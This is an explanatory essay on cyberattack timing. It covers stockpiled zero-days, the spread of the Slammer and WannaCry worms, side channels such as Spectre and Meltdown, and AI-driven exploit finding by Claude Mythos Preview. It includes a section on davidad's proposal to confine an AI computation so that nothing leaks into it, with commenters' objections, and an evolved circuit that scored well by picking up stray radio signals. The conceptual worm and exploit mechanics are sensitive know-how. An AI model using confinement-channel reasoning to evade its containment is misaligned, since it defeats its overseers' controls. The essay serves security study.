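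Their last case is about trade rather than computers. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars, and it abruptly stopped the shipments. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early, because the captain's release was a small gain and China could have kept its control of the supply for years if it had not used it.

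Axelrod and Iliev also thought China could not use the same threat again, but it restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. Importing countries had known about their dependence for fifteen years without ending it, so the resource had more stealth, in the model's sense, than the two had thought.

The four cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev inferred the persistence, stealth and stakes afterwards from the same histories they were explaining. When the spying seemed too early, they proposed values that would make it rational, but they concluded that China had made a mistake when the rare-earth embargo seemed too early. A real test would need estimates made before anyone knew when the attack would come.

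### What a quiet period proves

The model gives defenders a reason not to judge their safety by the attacks they see in ordinary times, since an attacker may be saving a valuable resource for a crisis.

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival holds a usable weakness, and knows that the rival would attack only at stakes of 16 or 32. Five years pass without an attack. If the defender knows that the stakes stayed below 16 throughout, the estimate stays at 50 per cent, because the rival would not have attacked with or without the weakness. If the defender doesn't know what the stakes were, the lack of an attack is evidence that the rival has no usable weakness. With a two-in-three chance each year that the stakes stay below 16, a rival with the weakness would go five years without attacking only 13 per cent of the time, (2/3)⁵, so the defender's estimate falls to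 about 12 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the weakness remains usable. At a persistence of 0.9 a year, an unused weakness has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years, so a defender can be somewhat reassured as time passes, unless the rival keeps finding new weaknesses. A quiet period is also no evidence of a hidden attacker, since a defender with no enemies would see the same thing.

Axelrod drew a related warning from his 1979 model. Leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become high, because an opponent who saves deception for important occasions will have behaved predictably until then.

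### Faster repair and earlier attacks

Axelrod and Iliev also considered the market in zero-days, where the most valuable reportedly sold for over $100,000 and the US government was the biggest buyer. More searching makes it more likely that someone else will find a given flaw and sell it to the potential target. This reduces persistence, so attackers lower their thresholds and use what they have sooner. The price of each zero-day should also fall. The supply was in no danger of running out, since researchers had found over 400 serious flaws in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome between 2009 and 2012.

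The next table applies their equation to the stakes that double from 1 to 32, again with stealth at half of persistence.

| Persistence | Lowest stakes at which to attack | Chance of an attack each year while the resource works | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 33% | 24.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 67% | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 11.0 |

When defenders find and fix weaknesses faster, attackers use them sooner but can expect to gain less in total. A defender who sees more attacks after improving its security may therefore still be better off.

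Closing flaws that nobody has used lowers persistence, which encourages early attacks, while responding faster after an attack lowers stealth, which encourages the attacker to wait. In the earlier example with stakes from 1 to 6 and a persistence of 0.9, a defender who always closed the weakness within a year of its first use would reduce stealth from 0.45 to 0 and raise the attacker's best threshold from 3 to 4.

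AI tools that find software flaws have made this a practical question. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, and The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* predicted that such tools would expose zero-days that states had held for years. IT Brief New Zealand concluded, as Axelrod and Iliev did, that an exploit is riskier to hold when others are more likely to find the same flaw, which pushes attackers to use it quickly.

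A forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, discusses whether the owners of such flaws would rush to use them before the fixes arrived. Its author, who disclaims any substantial background in computer security, gives no evidence that anyone has done so and several reasons to doubt it. The AI may find different flaws from the ones that states value most. The best opportunities may also be worth so much more than ordinary ones that waiting for them still makes sense. The table partly supports this second reason, because an attacker with a persistence of 0.5 still ignores the two lowest stakes.

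The post is less convincing when it suggests that states will feel less urgency if they expect AI to supply them with new flaws. By the same logic, an attacker who can easily replace a flaw loses little by exposing it, and so has a reason to attack at lower stakes.

### A defender who reacts, and a second attacker

The defender in Axelrod and Iliev's model makes no choices. Its vigilance affects persistence and stealth, but it does not set a trap, change its behaviour in a crisis or retaliate. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge this and suggest a fuller treatment in which both sides can attack and learn. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (2017), which Axelrod wrote with Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, takes a step in that direction by letting the victim decide whether to tolerate an attack or blame someone publicly.

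In *CyGym* (2025), a framework for simulating computer conflict, the defender starts with only a probability for each zero-day the attacker might hold. When the attacker uses one, the defender becomes certain of it and adds it to the list of possible attacks, and both sides can then change their strategies. How much the attacker loses by revealing a zero-day therefore depends on how the defender responds, whereas Axelrod and Iliev represent that loss with a fixed number.

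Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, object that models of this kind treat each side's capability as given, although attackers and defenders may now get theirs from the same AI model. In their game, an AI company decides who gets a new model and when. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and release a fix, and an attacker can keep exploiting the flaw while users install the fix. How long an exploit lasts therefore depends on the defender's work. But the defender in this game can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which removes the secrecy that makes the timing of an attack a problem.

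Axelrod also treated the stakes as given in his models, though people can sometimes influence them. He noted that treaty drafters can divide a troop withdrawal into stages of similar importance, so that neither side ever has an especially good moment to cheat.

A second attacker would change the timing even if the defender did nothing. Axelrod and Iliev do not work out this case, but their equation can be extended to it. Suppose two states hold the same flaw and face unrelated crises with stakes from 1 to 32, and each use by either state halves the flaw's chance of survival. If the flaw's persistence is 0.9, a state that held it alone would wait for stakes of at least 16. If each state expects the other to attack in some years, the flaw is less likely to last, and both do best to attack when the stakes are at least 8. While the flaw still works, each state then attacks in half of the years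 instead of a third.

The model also assumes that the attacker knows the full gain or loss in advance. Stuxnet's planners apparently did not, because they did not foresee that the code would escape. Errors of this kind may do an attacker little harm. In the high-persistence example, thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 give values within about 3 per cent of one another, but the attacker strikes in 83 per cent of years with a threshold of 2 and in 50 per cent with a threshold of 4. A defender who knew the attacker's persistence and stealth exactly would therefore still struggle to predict when the attack would come.

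## The Slammer worm, forecast in 2002 and seen in 2003

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, attackers can no longer exploit a flaw once the victim fixes it. On 25 January 2003, an unknown attacker released a worm, known as Slammer or Sapphire, that exploited a flaw Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. The worm still infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

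*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) argued that a worm could spread faster than people could respond. The paper was public by 24 May 2002, when Donelan (2002) recommended it to a mailing list of network operators in *Slightly Operational*. Because this forecast came before Slammer, the worm is better evidence than Stuxnet or the Spanish conquests, which analysts fitted to their theories afterwards.

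### The equation for a spreading worm

Staniford and colleagues started from Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft web servers on 19 July 2001. Each infected server tried internet addresses at random. Whenever it reached a server with the right flaw, it installed a copy of the worm, which began its own search. Their model of this process is:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

- a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and da/dt is how fast that share is growing at time t.
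- K is the initial compromise rate, the number of machines that one infected machine can infect per unit of time at the start, when almost every target is still clean.
- 1 − a is the share still clean. As it shrinks, more of the worm's attempts hit machines that already have it.

The solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is the time at which the worm has infected half the machines. This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a limited population. At first the infected share doubles at a steady pace, then it levels off as uninfected machines run out. The model assumes that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak and that all infected machines search equally fast.

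Code Red's traffic fitted the equation with K at about 1.8 per hour, so the number of infected servers doubled every 23 minutes at first (ln 2 divided by K). When the worm became active again on 1 August, K was only about 0.7. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues explain in *Internet Quarantine* why repairs slow a worm down. For a worm that searches at random, the rate at which each infected machine reaches vulnerable ones is K = r × N / 2³², where r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² is the number of possible addresses (about 4.3 billion). An attacker can raise K by searching faster or by choosing a flaw in more widespread software. Defenders can lower K by fixing machines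 before the outbreak.

### From fifteen minutes to thirty seconds

Code Red took most of a day to spread. Staniford and colleagues saw that it spent much of that time infecting the first 10,000 machines, and that an attacker could shorten this phase by listing likely targets in advance. Copies of the worm could also divide the remaining addresses among themselves to avoid repeating one another's attempts. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a fast worm with both features reached nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. The researchers called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame.

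The 2002 paper calculated that the worm could finish spreading in under thirty seconds if the attacker had listed almost every target beforehand. If each copy infects ten more machines, the worm can reach 3 million servers within seven generations, and each generation takes only a few seconds.

Specialists identified new worms mainly by emailing one another on a few mailing lists, which took hours at least. Staniford and colleagues proposed a national centre, modelled on the American Centers for Disease Control, that would develop automatic sensors and countermeasures. They also warned that a slow worm hidden in ordinary file-sharing traffic could spread for weeks without producing any unusual pattern. In one month, the file-sharing machines at a single university had exchanged data with about 9 million outside addresses. Such an attacker delays detection, so the worm has already spread by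 the time defenders begin to adapt.

### What the measurements showed

Slammer attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher. The team included Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, whose 2002 forecast the worm bore out.

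| | Code Red, 2001 | Simulated Warhol worm | Slammer, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines | About 360,000 | 300,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Addresses tried per second by each machine | About 10 | 100 | About 4,000 |
| Time to reach most of them | About 14 hours | About 15 minutes | Under 10 minutes |

Slammer searched for targets at random, like Code Red, with no target list and no way of dividing up the work. Mistakes in its random-number generator kept many copies from trying large parts of the internet. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes its speed to its size. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. The 2002 paper was right about the speed. It had mentioned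 faster searching as a possible improvement, but put more effort into cleverer methods that Slammer did not use.

With 4,000 attempts per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula for K predicts that the number of infected machines doubles about every 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds.

The worm's growth stopped following the equation after about three minutes. By then the infected machines were together scanning more than 55 million addresses per second, and that rate abruptly levelled off. Many connections were full, so new copies of the worm had to compete with old ones for capacity, and some networks had failed under the load.

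### What a response after five minutes could have saved

A doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a K of about 4.9 per minute. (The 2003 report gives 7 per minute, but in the logistic equation that would mean a doubling every 5.9 seconds.) Suppose that the worm started on one machine out of 75,000 and that, at a chosen moment, every network in the world blocked it at once. The equation gives these results:

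| Minutes before the block | Machines already infected | Machines saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 130 | almost all |
| 2 | about 14,400 | about 60,600 |
| 3 | about 72,700 | about 2,300 |
| 4 | all but about 18 | about 18 |
| 5 | practically all | less than one |

The real worm slowed down, so a block after five minutes would have saved more machines than this. At 4,000 attempts per second each, about 14,000 infected machines would produce the peak of 55 million attempts per second. If only that many were infected when growth levelled off after three minutes, and the total rate then stayed constant, about 13,000 of the 75,000 machines would still have been clean after five. By this rough estimate, a perfect worldwide block at that point would have protected at most about a sixth of the machines.

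Moore and colleagues' quarantine study reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. If a worm tries 1,000 addresses per second and 360,000 machines are vulnerable, defenders have about two minutes to react, even if every machine takes part in the defence. Slammer was nearly equivalent to this simulated worm, since it searched four times as fast among roughly a fifth as many vulnerable machines. When only the hundred best-connected internet providers, which carry about 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines, used filters, a simulated worm ten times slower than the first still infected 18 per cent of its targets within a day. Reacting faster did not help, because the worm spread through the few unfiltered paths.

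Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. They were lucky that few essential services needed the port (a numbered entry point for network traffic) that the worm used. The blocks relieved the overloaded networks, but by then the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

### A known flaw and an unknown connection

Microsoft (2002) had rated the flaw critical and published the patch on 24 July, so Slammer's victims were in a patch gap. The attacker did not have to discover anything, since much of the worm's code came from a published exploit.

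Some owners had understandable reasons for the delay. The flaw was also in a smaller database engine that Microsoft shipped inside other products, so people could run the vulnerable software without choosing to install a database. Microsoft's bulletin, which the company revised after the attack, warned that installing another fix later could overwrite the repaired files. The information chief of a six-hospital network told Berinato, in *Patch and Pray*, that new fixes arrived every day and he thought it safer to wait for the supplier to certify them as a set. Slammer disabled his network, and the doctors went back to paper. Dacey (2003), in *Information Security*, told Congress of media reports that the worm had also infected some of Microsoft's own systems.

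The worm's traffic alone disrupted flights, cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, although the worm contained no instructions to steal or destroy anything.

It also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, although the company's firewall blocked the port that Slammer used. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), a consultant had a line into the company's network behind the firewall, and the worm came through it from the consultant's infected server. Operators lost a safety display for almost five hours and the plant's process computer for about six, while the control and protection systems kept working. The commission had warned plant owners about such connections eleven months earlier. The company's IT staff dealt with the warning but did not tell the engineers who ran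 the plant's computers, who also had not heard of the patch.

### Why speed did not bring a decisive gain

Nicholas Weaver, one of the forecasters, said in an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version of the worm could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Only the attacker's choice of payload prevented this, so the limited damage does not show that the defence would have coped with a more destructive worm.

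Erasing drives would have been a disaster for many owners, but those with backups could have restored their data, and it is hard to say what the attacker would have gained. Moore and colleagues describe a version more useful to an attacker, in which the worm stops searching for new machines after ten minutes. Specialists might then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and the attacker could have kept hidden access to many of the 75,000 machines for later use. The attacker would still have needed a second operation to gain anything lasting.

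The logistic equation describes how quickly an attacker gets in, but not whether the owners can undo the damage. Slammer existed only in a machine's working memory, so Davis-Besse removed it by shutting down the server and kept it out by installing the patch. Staniford and colleagues also claimed that control of a million machines could play a significant role in a war between nations. Slammer did not test that claim, because it infected far fewer machines and gave its author no control over them.

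The Blaster worm attacked Windows in August 2003, less than four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and reportedly infected more than 120,000 computers in 36 hours. Fast worms became less common in the following years. In 2004 Microsoft used its second service pack for Windows XP to turn on the built-in firewall by default and press users to accept automatic updates. Home routers, which block unsolicited traffic to the computers behind them, also became standard.

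If such measures had removed nine-tenths of Slammer's targets, only 7,500 machines would have been at risk, and the formula for K suggests that the worm would have needed about 18 minutes to infect half of them instead of a little over two minutes. This protection works even if people respond slowly, because it is in place before the attack. It probably explains part of the decline, but criminals also had less use for conspicuous worms once they could make money from undetected access. Large outbreaks were still possible, since the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008.

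### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry, which broke out on 12 May 2017, spread automatically and carried a harmful payload that encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. Its exploit came from the US National Security Agency and had been published in April by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had released the patch in March, so this was another attack in the gap between a patch's release and its installation. The worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments.

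Before it encrypted anything, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it within hours of the outbreak, without knowing at first that this would stop the worm. The patch protected the machines that had it, but for the rest the outbreak ended early because of a feature the attackers had written. Without that feature, defenders would have had to block or patch the remaining machines while the worm was still spreading. Registering the address did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, so their owners had to restore them from backups or do without.

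## Physical channels left out of the design: the evolved radio and Spectre

Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant through a consultant's line that the plant's engineers could have found by tracing the cables. Other channels don't appear on any diagram. Engineers work from an abstract description of a computer, where a program reads values, changes them and writes them back. The physical machine also takes time for each step, draws current, warms up and gives off radio waves. The description omits these effects because they seldom change the result and nobody could design a large system while keeping track of them all. But when one of these effects varies with a secret, an attacker can use it to learn about the secret.

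A side channel is an effect of this kind that unintentionally leaks information from a machine. A covert channel can use the same effects, but someone sends information through it on purpose. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) lists power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and noise among the side channels that researchers have used to extract secret keys.

### Lampson's confinement problem

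Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program without letting it leak what it learns. A customer gives confidential data to a program that belongs to someone else, which Lampson calls the service. If the service does its job badly, the wrong answers are evidence. If it passes the data to its owner, the customer will generally see no sign of it. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three types:

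- Storage channels: the service leaves the data in a file or other storage that its owner can read. Even a rule against two programs using a file at once can carry a message, because the owner's program can check whether the file is in use.
- Legitimate channels: the owner has to receive a bill, and the service can encode data in the amount.
- Covert channels: the service uses something that nobody meant to carry information. For example, it can vary how hard it works the machine while another program watches the machine speed up and slow down.

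Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through a covert channel reliably, even if the channel is slow and noisy. The sender's effect on what the receiver observes can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is not zero.

Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed that the customer should determine everything the service puts into the bill and the covert channels. The customer can calculate the bill from published prices, and the owner can refuse the job. The operating system would hold the service's load on the machine to a pattern the customer had specified, by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk operations. If that is too wasteful, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how much information the channel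 carries. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, objects that such a limit may not reduce the harm, because a sender that chooses what to leak may need only one bit.

Lampson's plan requires a complete list of channels. He believed their number was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", yet he doubted anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered the range of leaks he had been able to think of.

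### A circuit that became a radio

An automated search can find a channel that its designers never considered. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set that frequency with a capacitor, which is expensive to provide for a chip when it has to be large, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without one.

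He used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a set of candidate designs, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats the process. Each candidate was a pattern of settings for electronic switches that connected ten transistors on a circuit board. A computer set the switches, measured the real board's output and calculated a score.

The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. Ten transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so a score based only on oscillation gave the algorithm nothing to improve. Layzell therefore gave points for any strong output, even noise, and more points for a steady frequency near the target. He did foresee one stray signal, from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 cycles per second, so he gave no frequency points for anything at or below 60.

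Half of the twenty runs produced true oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The automatic test had sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds, during which the signal was steady enough to earn a good score. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory.

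A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. Bird and Layzell identified the aerial as the metal tracks on the board and the input as an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. They confirmed the high resistance by observing that the output voltage of one of the circuits rose and stayed high when someone held a hand near it, and fell if that person was earthed. Their evidence for the signal's source is less direct. They write that it "seems" to have come from the PCs, and they do not describe switching the PCs off to see whether the signal disappeared.

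Other circuits depended on equally unlikely equipment in the room. One stopped working when the experimenters unplugged the oscilloscope, because it used the instrument as a path to earth. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation. Some of the true oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply.

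The algorithm contained no information about radio, so an attacker need not understand a channel to exploit it. But the algorithm needed many scored trials on the physical board. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation includes only the interactions its programmer specified. An attacker who searches blindly in this way needs the target or a physical copy of it, and some signal of whether each attempt is getting closer to success.

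The circuits also transferred badly to other hardware. When the experimenters replaced the transistors in an oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by up to 30 per cent. An attack that relied on the physical details of particular components might work on one machine and fail on another.

### How Spectre and Meltdown leak information

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processor design that did not have this limitation. They affected whole generations of chips at once, because both come from a method that chipmakers had used for years to make processors faster.

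A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value to arrive from main memory. To use that time, it predicts what the program will do next, saves a checkpoint and carries on, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is right, the processor keeps the results and has saved time; otherwise it discards them and returns to the checkpoint. In the abstract description of the machine, the discarded work has no effect.

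The discarded work does leave a physical trace. While it runs, the processor may copy data into its cache, a small, fast memory, and returning to the checkpoint does not remove that data. Cached data arrives sooner than data from main memory, so a program that measures the delay can infer what the discarded work accessed. An attacker who can influence the guess may be able to make the processor use a secret in work it later discards, then recover the secret from the timing.

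Meltdown lets a program read memory that belongs to the operating system, while Spectre makes another program leak the contents of its own memory. According to the discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, Spectre works against error-free programs, and the safety checks in well-written programs may make those programs more susceptible. Meltdown potentially affected almost every Intel processor made since 1995. Spectre affected nearly all computers and smartphones, including those with AMD and ARM processors.

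The weakness therefore existed for more than twenty years before anyone published it, though for much of that time the behavior behind it was not a secret. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, began reading Intel's manuals in late April 2017 to check whether the hardware could run some demanding code. He told Bloomberg that, according to the manuals, data fetched after a wrong guess would stay in the chip's memory (Davies, 2018, *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History*). Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed such errors had no security implications because the processor reversed their results. As at Pearl Harbor, the defenders knew the relevant fact and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

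### Why several teams found the flaws within months

Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. By the end of the year three teams had reported Meltdown and two people had reported Spectre. Intel told researchers at Graz University of Technology that they were the fourth to report this kind of attack within months, according to a *Wired* article quoted by Gruber (2018). Paul Kocher, one of the two who reported Spectre, called it "a crazy coincidence".

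Anders Fogh, a German security researcher who had come close to finding Meltdown, disagreed. Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, compares research on processors to mapping unknown country, where everyone sets out from the same published map. Researchers had studied leaks through caches since about 2005. By the end of 2016, they had shown that a processor did more work than it needed to when an ordinary program tried to read the operating system's memory, and that its guesses about a program's path leaked information. These results surrounded one blank spot, where Fogh thinks most researchers expected to find nothing. He suggested the idea to the Graz team in March 2017, but they were all sceptical and busy. In July he published the negative result of his own attempt.

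The Graz team later got another clue when it noticed that technology companies were working very hard to get a protective change into the Linux operating system. The only explanation the team could find was that the companies were secretly trying to fix a much larger flaw, according to the Taipei Times (2018). The discoveries were therefore not wholly independent, which helps explain why they came so close together even though the RAND study had found such collisions to be rare.

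This history suggests that an attacker who saves a secret flaw for a crisis can't rely on its past survival. Axelrod and Iliev's model gives each flaw a fixed chance of surviving another year, but someone who had discovered Meltdown in 2000 would have kept it for years and then lost it in 2017 because the research around it had matured. Defenders were also exposed during the seven months between Horn's report and the public disclosure, since a hostile group could have read the same papers and noticed the same changes to Linux.

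### The price of the fixes, and the flaws that followed

Software makers fixed Meltdown by separating the operating system's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs. This slows each switch between a program and the operating system, so programs that switch more often slow down more. Gizmodo reported in January 2018 that cloud services would probably be affected most and that home users might hardly notice. In 2026, TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* reported that the industry's fixes had slowed many chips significantly and left some computers unusable.

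Spectre had no single fix. Kocher and colleagues warned that turning off speculative execution, or adding an instruction to block it at every branch, would make programs run much more slowly. They regarded any software fix as a stopgap.

Related flaws have kept appearing. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper on leaks from cloud computers, cites a 2025 attack called SLAP on Apple's processors, which guess the memory address that a program will read next. Two more attacks became public in 2026:

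- TONTOU, by Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan at MIT, defeats a defence that clears the processor's stored predictions before sensitive code runs. A gap remains between the clearing and the moment the processor uses a prediction, and on some AMD chips it lasts only tens of nanoseconds. According to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*, the attack found and leaked a file of password hashes (scrambled passwords) in five of ten attempts. AMD released a patch, while Intel planned no further fix because it thought real attacks would depend on too many other conditions.
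- Branch Target Reuse, which a group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and its Italian collaborators disclosed in September, exploits predictions that outlast the code they were made for. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that it targets software that generates machine code as it runs, such as web browsers. The researchers recovered a password hash from Linux on Intel processors, and Linux now has fixes.

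The attacks are slow. TONTOU read 5.47 bytes per second with about 92 per cent accuracy, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Spectre v2 mitigations*. At that speed, an attacker would need more than ninety years to copy the 16 gigabytes of memory in an ordinary laptop, but only about twenty seconds to copy a hundred-character password hash once they had found it. Reports differ on the speed of Branch Target Reuse. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives about 8 bytes per second, while TechRadar gives an expected 5.7 kilobytes per second on one type of chip, fast enough to copy all 16 gigabytes in about a month.

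No large-scale attack through Spectre, Meltdown or their successors has become public. That is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a worm like Slammer, because these attacks leave no traces in ordinary log files. On their website, the discoverers answered "We don't know" to the question of whether anyone had used the flaws.

Attackers also have good reasons to prefer other methods. To use Spectre, they usually need to run a program on the victim's machine first, and someone who can do that often has easier ways to steal data. In Böhme and Moore's terms, Spectre is seldom the weakest link. It is most useful against a cloud server that runs programs for many customers, or against a browser that runs code from the websites it visits. Even there, Spectre reveals data but cannot alter it, so an attacker who steals a password still has to use it to gain anything further. The flaws therefore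 support the claim that an overlooked weakness can exist on billions of machines, but they are not an example of a decisive gain.

### Whether anyone can list the channels in advance

Kocher and colleagues were more pessimistic than Lampson about listing channels. Their experiments recovered secrets through the cache, but they concluded that virtually any observable effect of speculative execution could leak information, including delays in the arithmetic circuits and traffic to main memory. Defending only the cache would leave the other channels open. They wanted chipmakers to specify what a processor may and may not reveal, so programmers would know what they had to protect.

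Their proposal would add the missing effects to the abstract description. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, introduces formal methods for reasoning about programs on processors that speculate. With a formal model of the processor, an engineer may be able to prove that a program does not leak through the effects the model includes. The proof does not cover effects the model leaves out, as earlier descriptions left out the cache.

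The researcher known as davidad takes a different approach in *Side-channels*, a forum post from December 2022 or earlier. He accepts that leaks out of a computation are practically inevitable, because an outside observer can use any physical instrument. But he argues that engineers can prevent leaks into a computation, so that a program learns nothing about the world except what its inputs reveal. He has in mind an AI system trained for one narrow task, whose developers could keep it from learning any virology or human psychology.

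His reasoning can be written as a formula. Let s₀ be the program's starting state, including its input, and let each later state follow from the previous one by a fixed rule F:

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁)

The formula has no term for the room, the time of day or the builder of the machine. Two runs with the same input go through the same states wherever they take place, so the program's states carry no information about where it is running. The argument fails if the hardware adds a disturbance eₜ that varies with its surroundings, because the rule is then sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, eₜ). Davidad would therefore run the program without a clock, a network connection or any source of randomness, and use memory that corrects its own errors.

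Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- Spectre lets a program inside a web page read data from outside it, which looks like a leak inwards. Davidad answered that the program needs a clock, or some other function whose result varies from run to run.
- A program might improvise a clock from some other variation in the hardware. A 2023 attack on Apple devices, which *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* also cites, needed no timer. It shows that removing the obvious clock is not enough, but it does not refute davidad, who would remove every source of variation.
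- Rounding errors can reveal how many processors shared a calculation, even if they are identical in every run. This information comes from the rule F itself. Davidad thought that it said little about our world, since computers built by aliens might well use similar arithmetic. The commenter replied that each detail of the design gives away a few more bits.
- Cosmic rays can change a bit in memory. Davidad cited error rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours. He put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at 1 to 3 million device-hours, which gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults. A run a hundred times larger could have up to six, though he added that such errors are close to random and carry no useful facts about life on Earth.

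One commenter called the argument circular because, if outside information can enter only through variation, a machine with no variation is safe by definition. The hard part, in the commenter's view, was building one. Davidad pointed to blockchain programs, which must give identical results on every computer that runs them. He conceded that machine learning would take more work because its calculations run on many graphics chips at once, but he expected no noticeable loss of speed.

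Unlike with a list of channels, engineers can test the requirement by running the same program on the same input in two places and comparing every intermediate state. A difference reveals an outside influence, even one nobody had thought of. Layzell's oscillators would have failed this test as soon as he changed the transistors. Matching results prove less, since a rare disturbance might not have occurred during either run.

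Even a perfectly sealed computation has two open channels. Its output may influence the people who read it, and its input may already contain what the designers wanted to keep out. Davidad's examples of safe input are Go games a program plays against itself and simulations of simple moving objects. He warned against large collections of web pages and videos, which contain many facts about people and biology.

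## Claude Mythos Preview and the race to fix flaws first

Meltdown went unnoticed for more than twenty years, until several teams of specialists found it within months of one another. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find long-hidden software flaws with almost no human help. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it first to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could fix the most important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

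### What the model found

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an outsider crash the machine remotely. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, which nearly every large video service relies on, although testers routinely feed it millions of random files to see whether it crashes. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working exploit.

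The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to look for a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies then worked on different files, which kept them from finding the same flaw hundreds of times, and a final copy checked whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

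Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. However, Opus 4.6 was poor at exploiting them. Given known flaws in one component of the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

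### How much outsiders confirmed

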